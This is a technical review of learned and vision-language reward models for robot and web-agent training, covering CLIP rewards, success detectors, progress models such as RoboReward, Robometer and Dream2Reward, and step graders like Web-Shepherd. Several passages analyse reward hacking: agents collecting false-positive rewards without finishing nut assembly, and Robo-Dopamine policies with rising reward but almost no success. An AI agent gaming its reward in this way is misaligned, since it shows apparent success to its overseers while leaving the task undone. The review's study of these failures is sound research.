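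The weakness is that p only compares the listed sentences with one another, so it can be high even if none of them fits. Without the clock sentence, p in the bottom row would be 0.92, and the agent would earn a reward for opening the clock. Baumli and colleagues drew their decoys at random from goals that were achievable in the environment, then kept the same decoys throughout training so that the reward would not vary by chance. Because the decoys stay fixed, the agent can keep earning rewards for a common kind of failure that they leave out.

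### Rewards from CLIP alone

Baumli and colleagues tested the method in two environments. Playhouse is a simulated home in which the agent has to find an object, lift it, or put it near another one. AndroidEnv is an emulated phone on which the agent has to open one of ten common apps or, in a harder version, one of sixty. The researchers started the agents with random policies and tested them on goals not used in training. In both environments, the ground-truth reward rose along with CLIP's reward.

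As CLIP grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it classified recorded Playhouse episodes more accurately, and agents trained with its outputs as rewards earned more ground-truth reward. The two improved together here, although Huang and colleagues had found that high accuracy on recordings does not guarantee a useful reward.

The wording of the sentences also affected the results. On the phone, "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because CLIP learned from captions, which describe pictures and are seldom commands. Baumli and colleagues compared the wordings by the ground-truth reward their agents earned. Someone without access to that reward would have to choose the wording another way.

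CLIP is also fast. *Reward-Zero* (2026) adds a CLIP-based reward to handwritten ones and reports that this takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, while having a VLM write a caption takes about 2 seconds.

### Whether longer training would lead to gaming

Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking "within the training budget". They used the term to mean that the true reward falls while the VLM's reward keeps rising. Their result shows that an imperfect, frozen classifier can be accurate enough to train useful agents on these tasks. This may not hold with more training, because a more capable agent is also better at finding the classifier's mistakes.

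Ending the episode at the first reward stops an agent from collecting the same false positive repeatedly, but one false positive can still be worth more than the goal if it comes sooner. With γ = 0.99, a false reward at step 5 is worth 0.95 at the start of the episode and a true one at step 20 is worth 0.82, so an agent that discovers both will prefer the false one.

Their definition of hacking can also leave out an agent that learns half of its instructions properly and collects false positives on the rest, because its true reward may level off without falling. This is hard to check from the plots, which show CLIP's reward on the training goals but the true reward on held-out goals, so the gap between the curves combines CLIP's errors with the agent's difficulty generalising.

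The nut-assembly agents in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* collected rewards without ever finishing the task, which is a clear counterexample to any general claim that VLM rewards are safe from gaming. Even this might not fit Baumli and colleagues' definition, because the true reward was never high enough to fall. The outcomes may differ because of the tasks, since an open app fills the screen, whereas a nut held just above its peg looks a lot like a nut on the peg.

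### Asking a question about a video

A CLIP score for a single image may not be enough to judge an action. To judge whether an agent has followed "hit the candle using the pillow", an instruction from a DeepMind dataset, the classifier needs footage of the movement. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, therefore fine-tuned a model to answer questions about short videos, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They used a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, the VLM that Sumers and colleagues used for relabelling.

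Human raters marked the moment of success in each recorded attempt. Du and colleagues cut the recordings into seven-second clips, reduced each clip to eight frames, and labelled it "yes" if it ended in a successful state and "no" otherwise. They then trained the parts of Flamingo that process images and left its language layers unchanged.

They first used a simulated home, with 546,887 attempts for training, and compared Flamingo with a classifier designed for that environment. The results are in balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50 per cent:

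| Test videos | Specialised classifier (%) | Fine-tuned Flamingo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes | 80.6 | 83.4 |
| Familiar tasks, new agents | 85.4 | 85.0 |
| New tasks, new agents | 49.9 | 59.3 |

Human raters would score about 88 per cent, because they sometimes disagree. On new tasks, which included objects and actions missing from the training data, the specialised classifier did no better than chance. Flamingo scored 59.3 per cent, which is better but would still make a weak reward. Its false positive and false negative rates add up to about 81 per cent, so by the formula in *Rate or Fate?* the average reward for a success is about 0.19 higher than for a failure. At 83.4 per cent, the difference is 0.67.

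Flamingo coped much better than specialised classifiers with changes in what the camera saw. In another experiment, a real robot arm inserted or removed gears of three sizes, and each of the six tasks had its own specialised classifier. When the view came from a different camera, the specialised classifiers' average accuracy across the tasks fell from 98.3 to 65.7 per cent, while Flamingo's fell from 89.7 to 83.8. When the scene instead contained unfamiliar objects, the specialised classifiers averaged 87.6 per cent and Flamingo 88.8. The figures for the original scenes come mostly from episodes that were also in the training set, so the drops probably look larger than they would if the comparison used new episodes from the same camera.

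Ordinary videos of people doing chores were harder. Fine-tuned Flamingo scored 99 per cent on its training clips but 62 per cent on clips from new videos. Without fine-tuning, it scored 50 per cent, or 52 per cent with four examples in the prompt. In 2023, this model still needed many labelled examples before it could judge success.

Errors on clips can also add up over an episode. In the simulated home, Du and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the model's answer was yes for any of its clips. If each clip of a failed attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false yes, a failed attempt with three clips would have a 14 per cent chance of being counted as successful. An agent that gets a verdict every few seconds would face the same problem.

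Du and colleagues trained robot policies only by imitating human demonstrations that Flamingo classified as successful. These policies succeeded 55 to 75 per cent of the time on the six gear tasks. On a harder version of one task, they succeeded 30 per cent of the time when Flamingo selected the demonstrations and 33 per cent when the specialised classifier did. Because the demonstrations already existed, the policies could not search for behaviour that Flamingo would wrongly classify as successful. Du and colleagues wrote that the effects of false positives and false negatives needed more study before anyone used the model as a reward.

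### The probability of the instruction

A written "yes" looks the same whether the model was nearly certain or almost undecided. But a language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program can read those probabilities.

In *FoMo rewards*, Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues (2023) used pretrained vision and language models to estimate how likely the instruction is as a description of a video of the agent. Their reward is the sum of the log-probabilities of the instruction's tokens, given the video so far. If the agent picks up a plate, "pick up the cup" should become less likely. They connected a frozen image model to a frozen language model with a small network, which they trained on about 270,000 simulated robot episodes.

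Lubana and colleagues tested whether this reward was higher for correct videos than for altered ones on seven kinds of task, but they did not train any policies with it. For instructions to put one object into another, the average log-probability was −4.56 with the correct video, −5.72 with the video reversed, and −37.85 with a video of another episode. The reward was therefore much lower for unrelated videos, but only slightly lower for reversed videos, which showed the robot taking the object out instead of putting it in.

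Training the connecting network to give low scores to reversed videos and videos that repeat a single frame widened the gap. The correct video scored −6.55 and the reversed one −32.30. The test used the same kinds of alteration as the training, which makes this result less impressive. On rotation tasks, reversed videos still scored slightly higher than correct ones.

### The probability of "True"

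Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, also tried the probability of the instruction and found that it worked less well than a simpler method. They suspect that an object's name becomes likely as soon as the object is visible. If so, an apple on the table would raise the score for "peel the apple" even if the robot never touched it.

In their main method, the prompt contains the video and a statement that it shows a robot completing the instruction, followed by a request to decide whether the statement is true. The reward is

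r_t = log p("True" | video up to time t, instruction).

A probability of 0.05 gives a score of about −3.0, and 0.5 gives about −0.7. The score should rise as the robot gets closer to finishing, so it can be used to reward progress as well as to detect success. The VLM gets no further training, unlike Flamingo in Du and colleagues' experiments.

Chen and colleagues first measured whether the scores rose over time in 497 successful robot episodes. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that each sampled moment scored higher than the one before. With Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available VLM, the average correlation was 0.94. Prompting the same model to write progress estimates as numbers gave 0.32. Robometer, which was trained on robot data, scored 0.86.

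But a score that just counted frames would get a perfect 1 on this test, whatever the instruction. Chen and colleagues therefore paired 150 successful videos with instructions from other tasks. The average log-probability fell from −1.68 to −5.04, or from about 19 to 0.6 per cent, so the scores clearly depend on the instruction. Still, 19 per cent is low for videos that all show successes, so the scores are better for comparing videos than for estimating the chance of success.

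To detect success, Chen and colleagues combined the scores from two prompts and tested the combined score on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 94 per cent of the time, or 97 per cent with a larger version of the model. The figure for Robometer was 93 per cent. These percentages measure only how well the scores rank attempts, so a designer still has to choose a threshold for giving a reward. The combined score also depends on the average and spread of scores across all the attempts tested, and during live training these would have to come from earlier attempts.

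The method is also sensitive to the prompt's format. Putting the same prompt into a chat template cut the rank correlation for Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.95 to 0.50.

The model's score also hasn't been tested with a policy that could exploit it. Chen and colleagues used increases in the score to decide how strongly a robot should imitate each step of its demonstrations. Across six real tasks with ten trials each, the robot's total, which included credit for finished subtasks, rose from 28.7 to 40.7 out of 60. The gain is substantial, but the demonstrations were fixed, as in Du and colleagues' experiment.

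### What a stricter threshold costs

*VLAW* reports enough detail to calculate the downside of a high threshold. Its robot policy improves partly by learning from simulated attempts, in which a video model predicts what the cameras would show as the policy acts. A VLM classifies each simulated attempt as a success or a failure, and the policy learns to imitate the simulated successes along with its real ones.

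Of the 40 attempts that people labelled, 22 were successes. The VLM's written verdicts and the 0.8 cut-off sorted them as follows:

| Rule | Successes accepted | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written yes or no | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

The stricter rule raises precision from 65 per cent (15 of 23 accepted attempts) to 83 per cent (10 of 12), but lowers recall from 68 per cent (15 of 22 successes) to 45 per cent (10 of 22). It removes six false positives and adds five false negatives, so the total number of correct verdicts rises only from 25 to 26.

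These percentages are rough because they come from so few attempts. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the higher precision runs from about 55 to 95 per cent.

Losing some successes to exclude more failures makes sense for *VLAW* because imagined attempts are easy to generate. It generates 500 per task in each round. Suppose 46 per cent of them succeed, which was the starting policy's average success rate on the real robot. At the error rates in the table, the written verdicts would accept about 157 successes and 120 failures, while the stricter rule would accept about 105 successes and 30 failures. The policy would have about a third fewer successes to imitate, but about three quarters fewer failures.

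After two rounds, the policy succeeded 86.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 75.2 per cent for a policy that imitated only its real successes. The researchers did not train a policy on the written verdicts, so it is unknown how much of this improvement came from the threshold.

The same rule would give much less precise rewards to an agent that rarely succeeds. If only 50 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, the stricter rule would accept about 23 of them, along with 106 of the 950 failures. Precision would be 18 per cent, compared with 7 per cent using the written verdicts. Early in training on a sparse-reward task, most of the rewards could therefore be false, even with a cut-off that looked safe on a balanced set of videos.

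Low recall also does more harm when an agent rarely succeeds, because each success the classifier rejects may have taken many attempts to produce. For this reason, BiMI set a threshold intended to accept at least 90 per cent of correct pairs. The right threshold depends on how often the agent succeeds and on the resources each attempt requires, and both change during training.

A high threshold does not protect against confident mistakes. If the VLM assigns a probability of 0.95 to the task being done when the gripper is only hiding the block it was supposed to stack, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 still counts the attempt as a success.

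### Changing the question instead

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* also favours precision, but rewrites the instruction that the VLM receives instead of moving a threshold. Before the robot starts to learn, a second VLM looks at a demonstration, the current wording and some of the wrong verdicts it produced, and proposes a new wording. The program keeps the new wording if it improves

share of negatives rejected + 0.01 × share of positives accepted.

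False positives count a hundred times as much as false negatives. A perfect instruction scores 1.01, but one that makes the VLM answer "no" to everything still scores 1.00. Once the search found such an instruction, it rarely went on to find a better one. The researchers therefore ran the search several times from different starting points, with different VLMs proposing the changes, and kept the best result.

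The rewritten instructions led to better policies than other VLM rewards on a range of simulated robot tasks, and also worked on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. The search needs only a few demonstrations because it tests the VLM on every partial video, from the first frame alone to the complete episode. These partial videos are good for correcting a VLM that labels a task complete too early, as in nut assembly. But every negative example is the beginning of an expert's attempt, so the search doesn't cover the clumsier failures a robot makes while learning.

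## Reward models trained on robot data, and how they are tested

Large collections of robot recordings also contain few clumsy failures. Open X-Embodiment, which pools about a million recordings from many laboratories, consists of demonstrations in which the robot completes its task. Laboratories make these recordings to train policies by imitation, for which failed attempts are of little use. But a network can't learn to recognise failure from successes alone. If the top score is correct for every training video, a network that always outputs it makes no errors in training, but would then reward a robot for anything it did.

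The *RoboReward* project, published in January 2026, creates the missing examples of failure from examples of success. It produced a training set, a benchmark and two reward models, which are networks whose output is used as the reward.

### Turning successes into failures

One way to create a failure example is to keep the video of a success and change the instruction, which is the reverse of hindsight relabelling. Suppose a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. The same video would count as partial progress if the instruction had been to put the pepper on the shelf, because the robot did handle the pepper, and as no progress if the instruction had been to clean the pot.

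Goyal and colleagues had also used swapped descriptions as negative examples, but they took theirs from other clips. Here, a VLM first describes the video in detail, and language models then write new instructions that the robot's behaviour would fulfil only partly or not at all, each with a score. Finally, a VLM rejects any example whose instruction doesn't fit the scene or whose score looks wrong.

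The researchers also kept the instruction unchanged but cut each video short at several points, then ran the same kind of check on the shortened videos. If a video stops while the pepper is still in the gripper, for example, the task is incomplete.

The scores run from 1 to 5. A 1 means no progress towards the goal, and a 2 means a small but insufficient change. A 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, a 4 means one minor requirement is unmet, and a 5 means the task is complete. The original demonstrations all get a 5. The researchers added some natural failures from RoboArena, a set of real attempts by robot policies that people had already scored.

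Two reward models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, are versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL trained on 45,072 examples. Each takes an instruction and a video of an episode, and outputs one score.

The researchers chose a graded score because of an experiment on three simulated tasks, in which they trained VLMs to predict either success (yes or no) or progress and used each as a reward. Policies learned much more slowly from the yes-or-no model. A perfect yes-or-no reward from the simulator worked slightly better than the learned progress scores, so a yes-or-no reward carries enough information for these tasks. The slower learning more likely came from the size of the model's mistakes. A yes-or-no model that mistakes a near miss for a success gives it the full reward, while a graded model might only give it a 5 instead of a 4.

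### Twenty-two models on one benchmark

The benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, with task descriptions that do not occur in the training set. A person checked every score, and the researchers discarded the examples that failed. They measured each model's mean absolute error, the average distance between its score and the correct one. A score of 4 when the correct score is 5 is an error of 1.

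| Rank | Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B, without the extra training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 16 | Qwen3-VL 4B, without the extra training | 1.032 | 0.929 |

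The general models in the table date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about newer ones. Performance varied a lot between robots and scenes. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one subset and 1.37 on another. RoboReward 8B came first overall, but its error reached 1.39 on a two-armed robot.

The overall error is an average over subsets. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 examples, but the figures in the table imply that it makes up only about 4.5 per cent of that average. The rest comes from Open X-Embodiment, where every example with a low score is a successful attempt that was given a new instruction or had its ending removed. A model trained on such examples has an advantage there. The extra training reduced the 8B model's error by 0.234 on the Open X-Embodiment subsets, but by only 0.079 on RoboArena.

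The researchers also trained the 4B model without the artificial failures. Its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, while its error on RoboArena hardly changed, from 0.806 to 0.797. They conclude that RoboArena's failures, which all come from one type of robot, are too narrow to train a general model. That may be right, but adding the artificial failures did not improve the model's accuracy on the natural ones. The benchmark has no natural failures from other robots, so it can't be used to test whether artificial failures help with those.

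### Training a robot on the scores

A more direct test is to use the scores as a reward. The researchers used DSRL, a reinforcement learning method, to fine-tune a robot arm's policy that had learned many tasks by imitation. Training lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the arm had at least 85 attempts. At the end of each attempt, it received one reward, either a VLM's score or a 1 or 0 from a person. The two tasks were not in the VLM's training data.

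| Source of reward | Toy monkey placed on towel (%) | Drawer opened (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| A person | 75 | 90 |

RoboReward 8B was a useful reward on both tasks. But each percentage comes from only 20 trials, so the difference between 50 and 75 per cent is five successes.

The two VLMs ranked in the same order as on the benchmark, but their benchmark scores were far apart. GPT-5 mini, which nearly tied for first place, would have been a harder comparison. The researchers also didn't train the arm with the original Qwen3-VL as the reward model, so the results don't show how much the artificial failures contributed to the policy's performance.

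### Teaching a model that progress can fall

RoboReward gives one score at the end of an episode. A model that gives a progress reward at every step needs a training target for every step.

LOReL (Nair et al., 2022) avoided such targets. It used offline (previously recorded) robot data, for which crowd workers wrote instructions. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a July 2026 survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, lists LOReL among methods that compare the scene before and after. With such a comparison, a drawer that was open from the start need not count as a success for "open the drawer". The survey also lists LOReL among rewards for planning, in which a robot scores the predicted results of several actions before choosing one.

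Many later systems take their targets from the clock, as PixL2R did, so frame t of a successful video with T frames has a target of t/T. These labels are free, but they never fall. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, made them fall by playing part of the video backwards. For example, take a ten-frame video of a robot picking up a cup, play it to frame 6 and then rewind to frame 3. The targets are

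0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3.

The result looks like an attempt in which the robot grasped the cup and then lost its grip. A video paired with the wrong instruction has a target of 0 throughout.

A network could still predict these rising targets by counting frames. ReWiND therefore marks only the first frame's position, so the network can distinguish pulling from pushing but isn't given the positions of later frames.

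Zhang and colleagues trained the ReWiND reward model on five demonstrations of each of 20 simulated Meta-World tasks and on part of the Open X-Embodiment dataset. They used it to reward policies on eight new tasks. Average success was 79 per cent, counting only the middle half of the results, compared with about 40 per cent for the best alternative. On five tasks with a real two-armed robot, an hour of training raised average success from 12 to 68 per cent.

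Besides the learned reward, these policies relied on a separate success signal that gave a bonus and ended the episode. In the real-world experiments, a person provided this signal. ReWiND uses the progress score itself, not the change in it, as the reward at every step, so the bonus must be large enough that finishing earns more reward than waiting near the goal.

### Comparing whole attempts

Rewinding produces artificial failures. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, also trained on real failures, from a collection of over a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot. Real failures are hard to grade frame by frame. If a robot grasps a marker, drops it and grasps it again, there is no obvious score for each frame, but a person can easily tell that the attempt was worse than a clean success.

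During training, Robometer therefore takes two videos and one instruction, and predicts which video fits the instruction better. The pair may be a success and a failure at the same task, videos of two different tasks, or a video played forwards and the same video rewound. The model also learns to predict progress at each frame, where a target exists, and whether the task is complete. Training minimises the sum of the three losses:

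L = L_preference + L_progress + L_success.

Both videos have eight frames, so their length gives no clue to their quality. After training, the model predicts progress and success from a single video, and these predictions serve as the reward. The comparisons still influence them because all three predictions come from the same network.

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on a real robot arm, again with DSRL. On a one-stage task, success rose from 20 to 85 per cent, compared with 55 per cent with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20 to 70 per cent, while the policy trained with RoboReward stayed at 20. They report that RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and rewarded the mistake.

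The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward. Liang and colleagues used its 4B version, which had a larger error than the 8B version on RoboRewardBench. They also used its scores to guide the arm and to decide when to end an episode, although its developers designed it to score complete episodes. A scoring mistake partway through an episode is more harmful in this setting because it can stop the arm before the arm has a chance to succeed.

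Robometer's advantage isn't only due to its larger dataset. When Liang and colleagues trained it on RoboReward's data, it ranked attempts by quality with a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B and 0.47 for RoboReward 8B. With its own data it reached 0.64. (The text of the paper gives 0.66 for the last figure.)

### Scoring the movement instead of the scene

The remaining approach is to train only on successes. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) does this with videos of robots and people. Given an instruction and the last few images, its model predicts what the scene would look like half a second later if the task were going well. The reward depends on how closely the actual change matches the predicted one.

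An image encoder turns each image into a list of numbers. The expected change is the predicted list minus the current one, and the actual change is the list half a second later minus the current one. Let θ be the angle between these two changes, and let m be the length of the shorter one divided by the length of the longer one. The reward is

r = m cos θ − 0.3 (1 − m),

with limits at −1 and 1. A movement in the right direction at the expected speed earns 1. One in the right direction but half as large has m = 0.5, so it earns 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, and one twice as large earns the same. If nothing moves, the reward is about −0.3. A movement of the expected size in the opposite direction earns −1.

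A stalled robot therefore loses reward even if its gripper is right beside the goal. The reward rises when the robot starts moving correctly again. But the formula covers only half a second at a time and doesn't measure how much of the task is complete, so it can't replace a check for success.

The main test used offline reinforcement learning on four real tabletop tasks. For each task, Zhang and colleagues combined 50 human demonstrations with 50 attempts by a policy, and used different reward models to score every movement. In 200 trials per policy, the one trained by imitation alone succeeded 17 per cent of the time. Success was 34.5 per cent with Dream2Reward, 28 per cent with Robometer and 22.5 per cent with Robo-Dopamine, another progress model. Dream2Reward's improvement over imitation is too large to be chance, but its lead over Robometer, 69 successes to 56, could be due to chance.

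They also trained simulated policies from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave. Policies trained with Dream2Reward reached nearly full success on both tasks, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine solved neither, although their rewards increased. On the microwave task, the 20 per cent of checkpoints with the highest Robo-Dopamine rewards had an average success rate of 0.5 per cent, a clear case of specification gaming. The comparison didn't include Robometer, so it doesn't show that progress rewards in general fail on these tasks.

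### Why a dropped object can still earn a high score

Suppose a robot carries a marker towards a pen holder and drops it just before the end. In successful videos, a gripper close to the holder means the task is almost complete. A model trained only on targets that rise throughout each video has learned to give such views a high score, and has no training examples in which the score falls. It is therefore likely to score the task as nearly complete even though the gripper is empty.

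In an example from Liang and colleagues, Robometer's estimate rises as a robot arm approaches a holder and drops sharply when the marker falls, while RoboReward's stays high. RoboReward learns from shortened videos that an unfinished attempt deserves a lower score, but in all of those videos the robot was on its way to succeeding when the video stopped.

Rewinding only partly fixes this. In a rewound video, the gripper carries the marker back the way it came, whereas in a real drop the marker falls and the gripper stays near the holder. The *Dream2Reward* experiments included many failed attempts that looked nearly complete before the robot dropped something or stalled. Progress scores often stayed high afterwards, even though Robometer's training had included both rewound videos and real failures.

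Wang, Niu and colleagues (October 2026) recorded 3,156 episodes for the benchmark in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, in which a robot handles parcels or scans and stores medicine bottles. In 263 of them the robot makes a mistake, such as dropping an object, and then recovers. People marked where each mistake began and ended, and the correct progress value falls during that interval.

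A model can pass a test of whether its scores rise with time by counting frames. Wang and colleagues point out that the same test can also penalise correct scores. Suppose an object falls halfway through a task and the correct values at ten moments are

0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0.

The correct values have a rank correlation of 0.83 with time, so a test that scores models by this correlation ranks a model that reports every value correctly below one that only counts frames. Wang and colleagues instead compare the values each model reports with the correct ones.

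Those values are approximate, because during a mistake they fall no faster than they had been rising. If progress had been rising by 0.01 per frame and the mistake lasts ten frames, the value falls by at most 0.1, even if the robot has to start the grasp again. Mistakes also take up only about 3 per cent of the frames in the bottle task and less than 0.1 per cent in the parcel task, so a model's average error depends mostly on how well it handles the other frames.

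Their own model, REMORA, keeps a memory of earlier images and outputs a probability for each possible progress value. Two stages of a task can look alike, for instance before and after the robot has scanned a bottle, so the probabilities may have two peaks. REMORA uses the peak nearest its previous estimate. On the bottle task, its average error was 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the median of the same probabilities instead raised the error to 0.060.

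SARM, an earlier progress model, had an average error of 0.035 on the same task and ordered the frames slightly better than REMORA. Wang and colleagues had trained SARM on the same falling targets, so this comparison doesn't show how an always-rising model would perform.

### Faithful scores and useful rewards

The survey by Zhang and colleagues distinguishes whether a score faithfully represents progress from whether it helps a robot learn. A score may be accurate but too slow or too noisy for training, and a robot may still reach the goal using an inaccurate one. A better policy is also weak evidence that the score is accurate, because the result depends on how the robot explores, how people reset the scene and which learning algorithm it uses.

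Tests of faithfulness can disagree too. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer only to predict progress, its scores on new successful videos had a correlation of 0.93 with time. This barely changed when they added the comparisons (0.95) and then the real failures (0.94). But the correlation between its scores and the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts rose from 0.31 to 0.54 and then to 0.64. If there were no ties, the share of pairs in the right order rose from about 66 to 82 per cent. A test on successful videos alone would have shown almost none of this improvement.

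ReWiND reports a similar result from letting the reward network see every frame's position. On successful videos from new tasks, the correlation between the network's scores and time rose from 0.79 to 0.85, but it ranked failed and successful attempts less well (0.71, down from 0.82). The paper suggests that the network had learned to raise its score regardless of what the video showed.

It would be natural to conclude that ranking attempts is the better guide to policy learning. However, the simulated ReWiND experiments don't support this:

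| Reward model | Correlation with time on successful videos | Ranking of failures and successes | Policy success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.83 | 0.82 | 79 |
| Video-Language Critic | 0.64 | −0.18 | about 40 |
| LIV, fine-tuned | 0.55 | 0.47 | lower |

Video-Language Critic, a model trained to score later frames above earlier ones, tended to rank failures above successes. It still trained better policies than LIV, which ranked successes and failures much more accurately. The success bonus may explain this, because a reward that leads the robot towards the goal can be useful even if it overrates near misses, as long as another signal identifies the real successes. On the real robot, Video-Language Critic raised the success rate only from 8 to 10 per cent.

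The choice of test recordings can also inflate a score. On 400 recordings from the four tabletop tasks, Dream2Reward scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 95 per cent of the time, and Robometer did so 93 per cent of the time. But 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, and all 166 failures came from a policy. A model that could only distinguish human from policy control would rank every demonstration above every failure and guess on the other 34 successes. It would score (200 + 17)/234, or about 93 per cent, without recognising success. Comparing only the policy's successes and failures would remove this shortcut.

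Results also differ between research groups. Chen and colleagues found that the probability a VLM assigns to "True" followed time more closely than Robometer's scores did. Liang and colleagues found the opposite, with a correlation of about 0.4 for the VLM method and over 0.9 for Robometer. Liang's group used different videos and a different correlation measure, which favours a steady rise. The prompt's format may also have contributed to the disagreement.

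### Which measures have predicted policy success

Several studies compare an offline measure, calculated on recordings, with the success of policies trained on the same reward model:

| Offline measure | Source | Agreement with policy success | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on the 1–5 scale | *RoboReward* | Correlation of 0.83 | 3 simulated |
| Average error on the 1–5 scale | *RoboReward* | The more accurate of two models did better | 2 real |
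| Ranking of attempts by quality | Liang and colleagues | The best of three versions learned fastest | 2 simulated |
| Ranking of failures and successes | *ReWiND* | The best model came first, but the other two were reversed | 8 simulated |
| Correlation with time | *ReWiND* | Three models in the same order | 8 simulated |
| Share of success–failure pairs in the right order | *Dream2Reward* | Three models in the same order | 4 real |

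Average error has the strongest evidence, because *RoboReward* is the only one of these studies to report a correlation between an offline measure and policy success. The researchers measured a VLM's error before training and at several points during it, then trained policies with each version. The result shows that a reward model becomes more useful as it becomes more accurate on a particular set of tasks, but not that people can use average error to choose between two different models, which is what benchmarks are for.

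Which reward model scores better can depend on the benchmark. RoboReward 8B has a smaller error than RoboReward 4B on RoboRewardBench, but Liang and colleagues found that the 4B version ranked attempts slightly better. Nobody in these studies trained the same robot with both models.

The experiment with three versions of Robometer can't show which measure matters either, because the version that trained policies fastest had both the best ranking of attempts and the best correlation with time. The experiment's two tasks were closing a drawer and closing a microwave, where the robot carries nothing it could drop. Wang and colleagues' benchmark includes drops, but they trained no policies with their progress estimates.

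## Step-by-step graders for agents that use websites

Web agents are language models that carry out instructions on websites. An agent reads the user's instruction and the current page, then outputs an action such as clicking a button, typing in a search box or scrolling. It sees the page as a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a text outline of the buttons, links and fields), or both. A task can take dozens of actions, but the reward usually comes from a single check at the end. Many experiments use WebArena, a set of working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map, or WebArena-Lite, which contains 165 of its tasks.

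### Turning an instruction into a checklist

*Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) trained a grader, also called Web-Shepherd, that scores every step. The grader first writes a new checklist of subgoals for each instruction, usually three to five. The items are deliberately broad. For example, setting two filters counts as a single item, "filtering", so the agent can set them in either order. ELLA's bonuses also rewarded subtasks, but a designer chose those in advance.

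When the agent proposes an action, Web-Shepherd reads the checklist, the current page, the earlier actions and the agent's stated reason for the new one. It writes a short assessment, then labels each item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". For a checklist with L items, the score is

r = (1/L) Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)],

where the sum covers the items and P is the probability that the model gives to each label. Kim and colleagues average this over five sampled assessments. Using the written labels instead of their probabilities made the grader less accurate, probably because several actions often got the same labels and therefore tied.

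### Human actions and rejected ones

To build the training data, annotators wrote tasks for 50 websites and recorded themselves completing them, which produced 851 usable tasks. GPT-4o then wrote a checklist for each task from the instruction and the recording. Several language models proposed alternatives to the 9,473 human actions, and Kim and colleagues kept 30,960 of these alternatives as examples of wrong actions.

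An agent's action can differ from the human's and still be correct, for example when one clicks on a search box before typing and the other types in it directly. Kim and colleagues used rules to remove such cases, but acknowledge that the rules miss some. AGILE's classifier had a similar flaw, because its labels also recorded who produced the behaviour, not whether it was correct.

The human recordings contained no written reasons, so a vision-language model added them afterwards, with access to the page that each action led to. The models that proposed the rejected actions presumably generated their reasons without access to the resulting page. The grader may therefore have learned partly to recognise reasons written with hindsight.

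To measure accuracy, Kim and colleagues built WebRewardBench, which has 776 steps from 220 tasks. Each step has one human action and four rejected ones, so random guessing would pick the human action 20 per cent of the time. The table shows results for graders given a correct checklist. Mind2Web is a collection of recorded tasks on real websites.

| Grader | WebArena steps correct (%) | WebArena tasks with every step correct (%) | Mind2Web tasks in new domains with every step correct (%) |
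|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 53.6 | 15.0 | 11.6 |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 85.5 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 95.7 | 85.0 | 61.2 |

When the larger Web-Shepherd wrote its own checklists, the last two figures fell to 80.0 and 43.8 per cent. Judging by its percentages, the WebArena part has only 20 tasks, so 85 per cent is 17 of them.

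The comparison also favours Web-Shepherd. GPT-4o-mini was one of the three models that supplied the rejected actions, so it was sometimes grading its own choices. In both the test and the training data, the correct action always came from a person and the wrong ones from models, so a grader trained on that data could score well by telling human actions from model actions.

### Choosing actions without training the agent

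A test without this shortcut takes all the candidate actions from the same model. On WebArena-Lite, Kim and colleagues had an agent propose five actions at each step and carried out the one with the highest score. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Agent | No grader | GPT-4o-mini as grader | Web-Shepherd, 3 billion | Web-Shepherd, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.6 | 24.2 | 32.1 | 34.5 |
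| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 26.7 | 37.0 | 39.4 |

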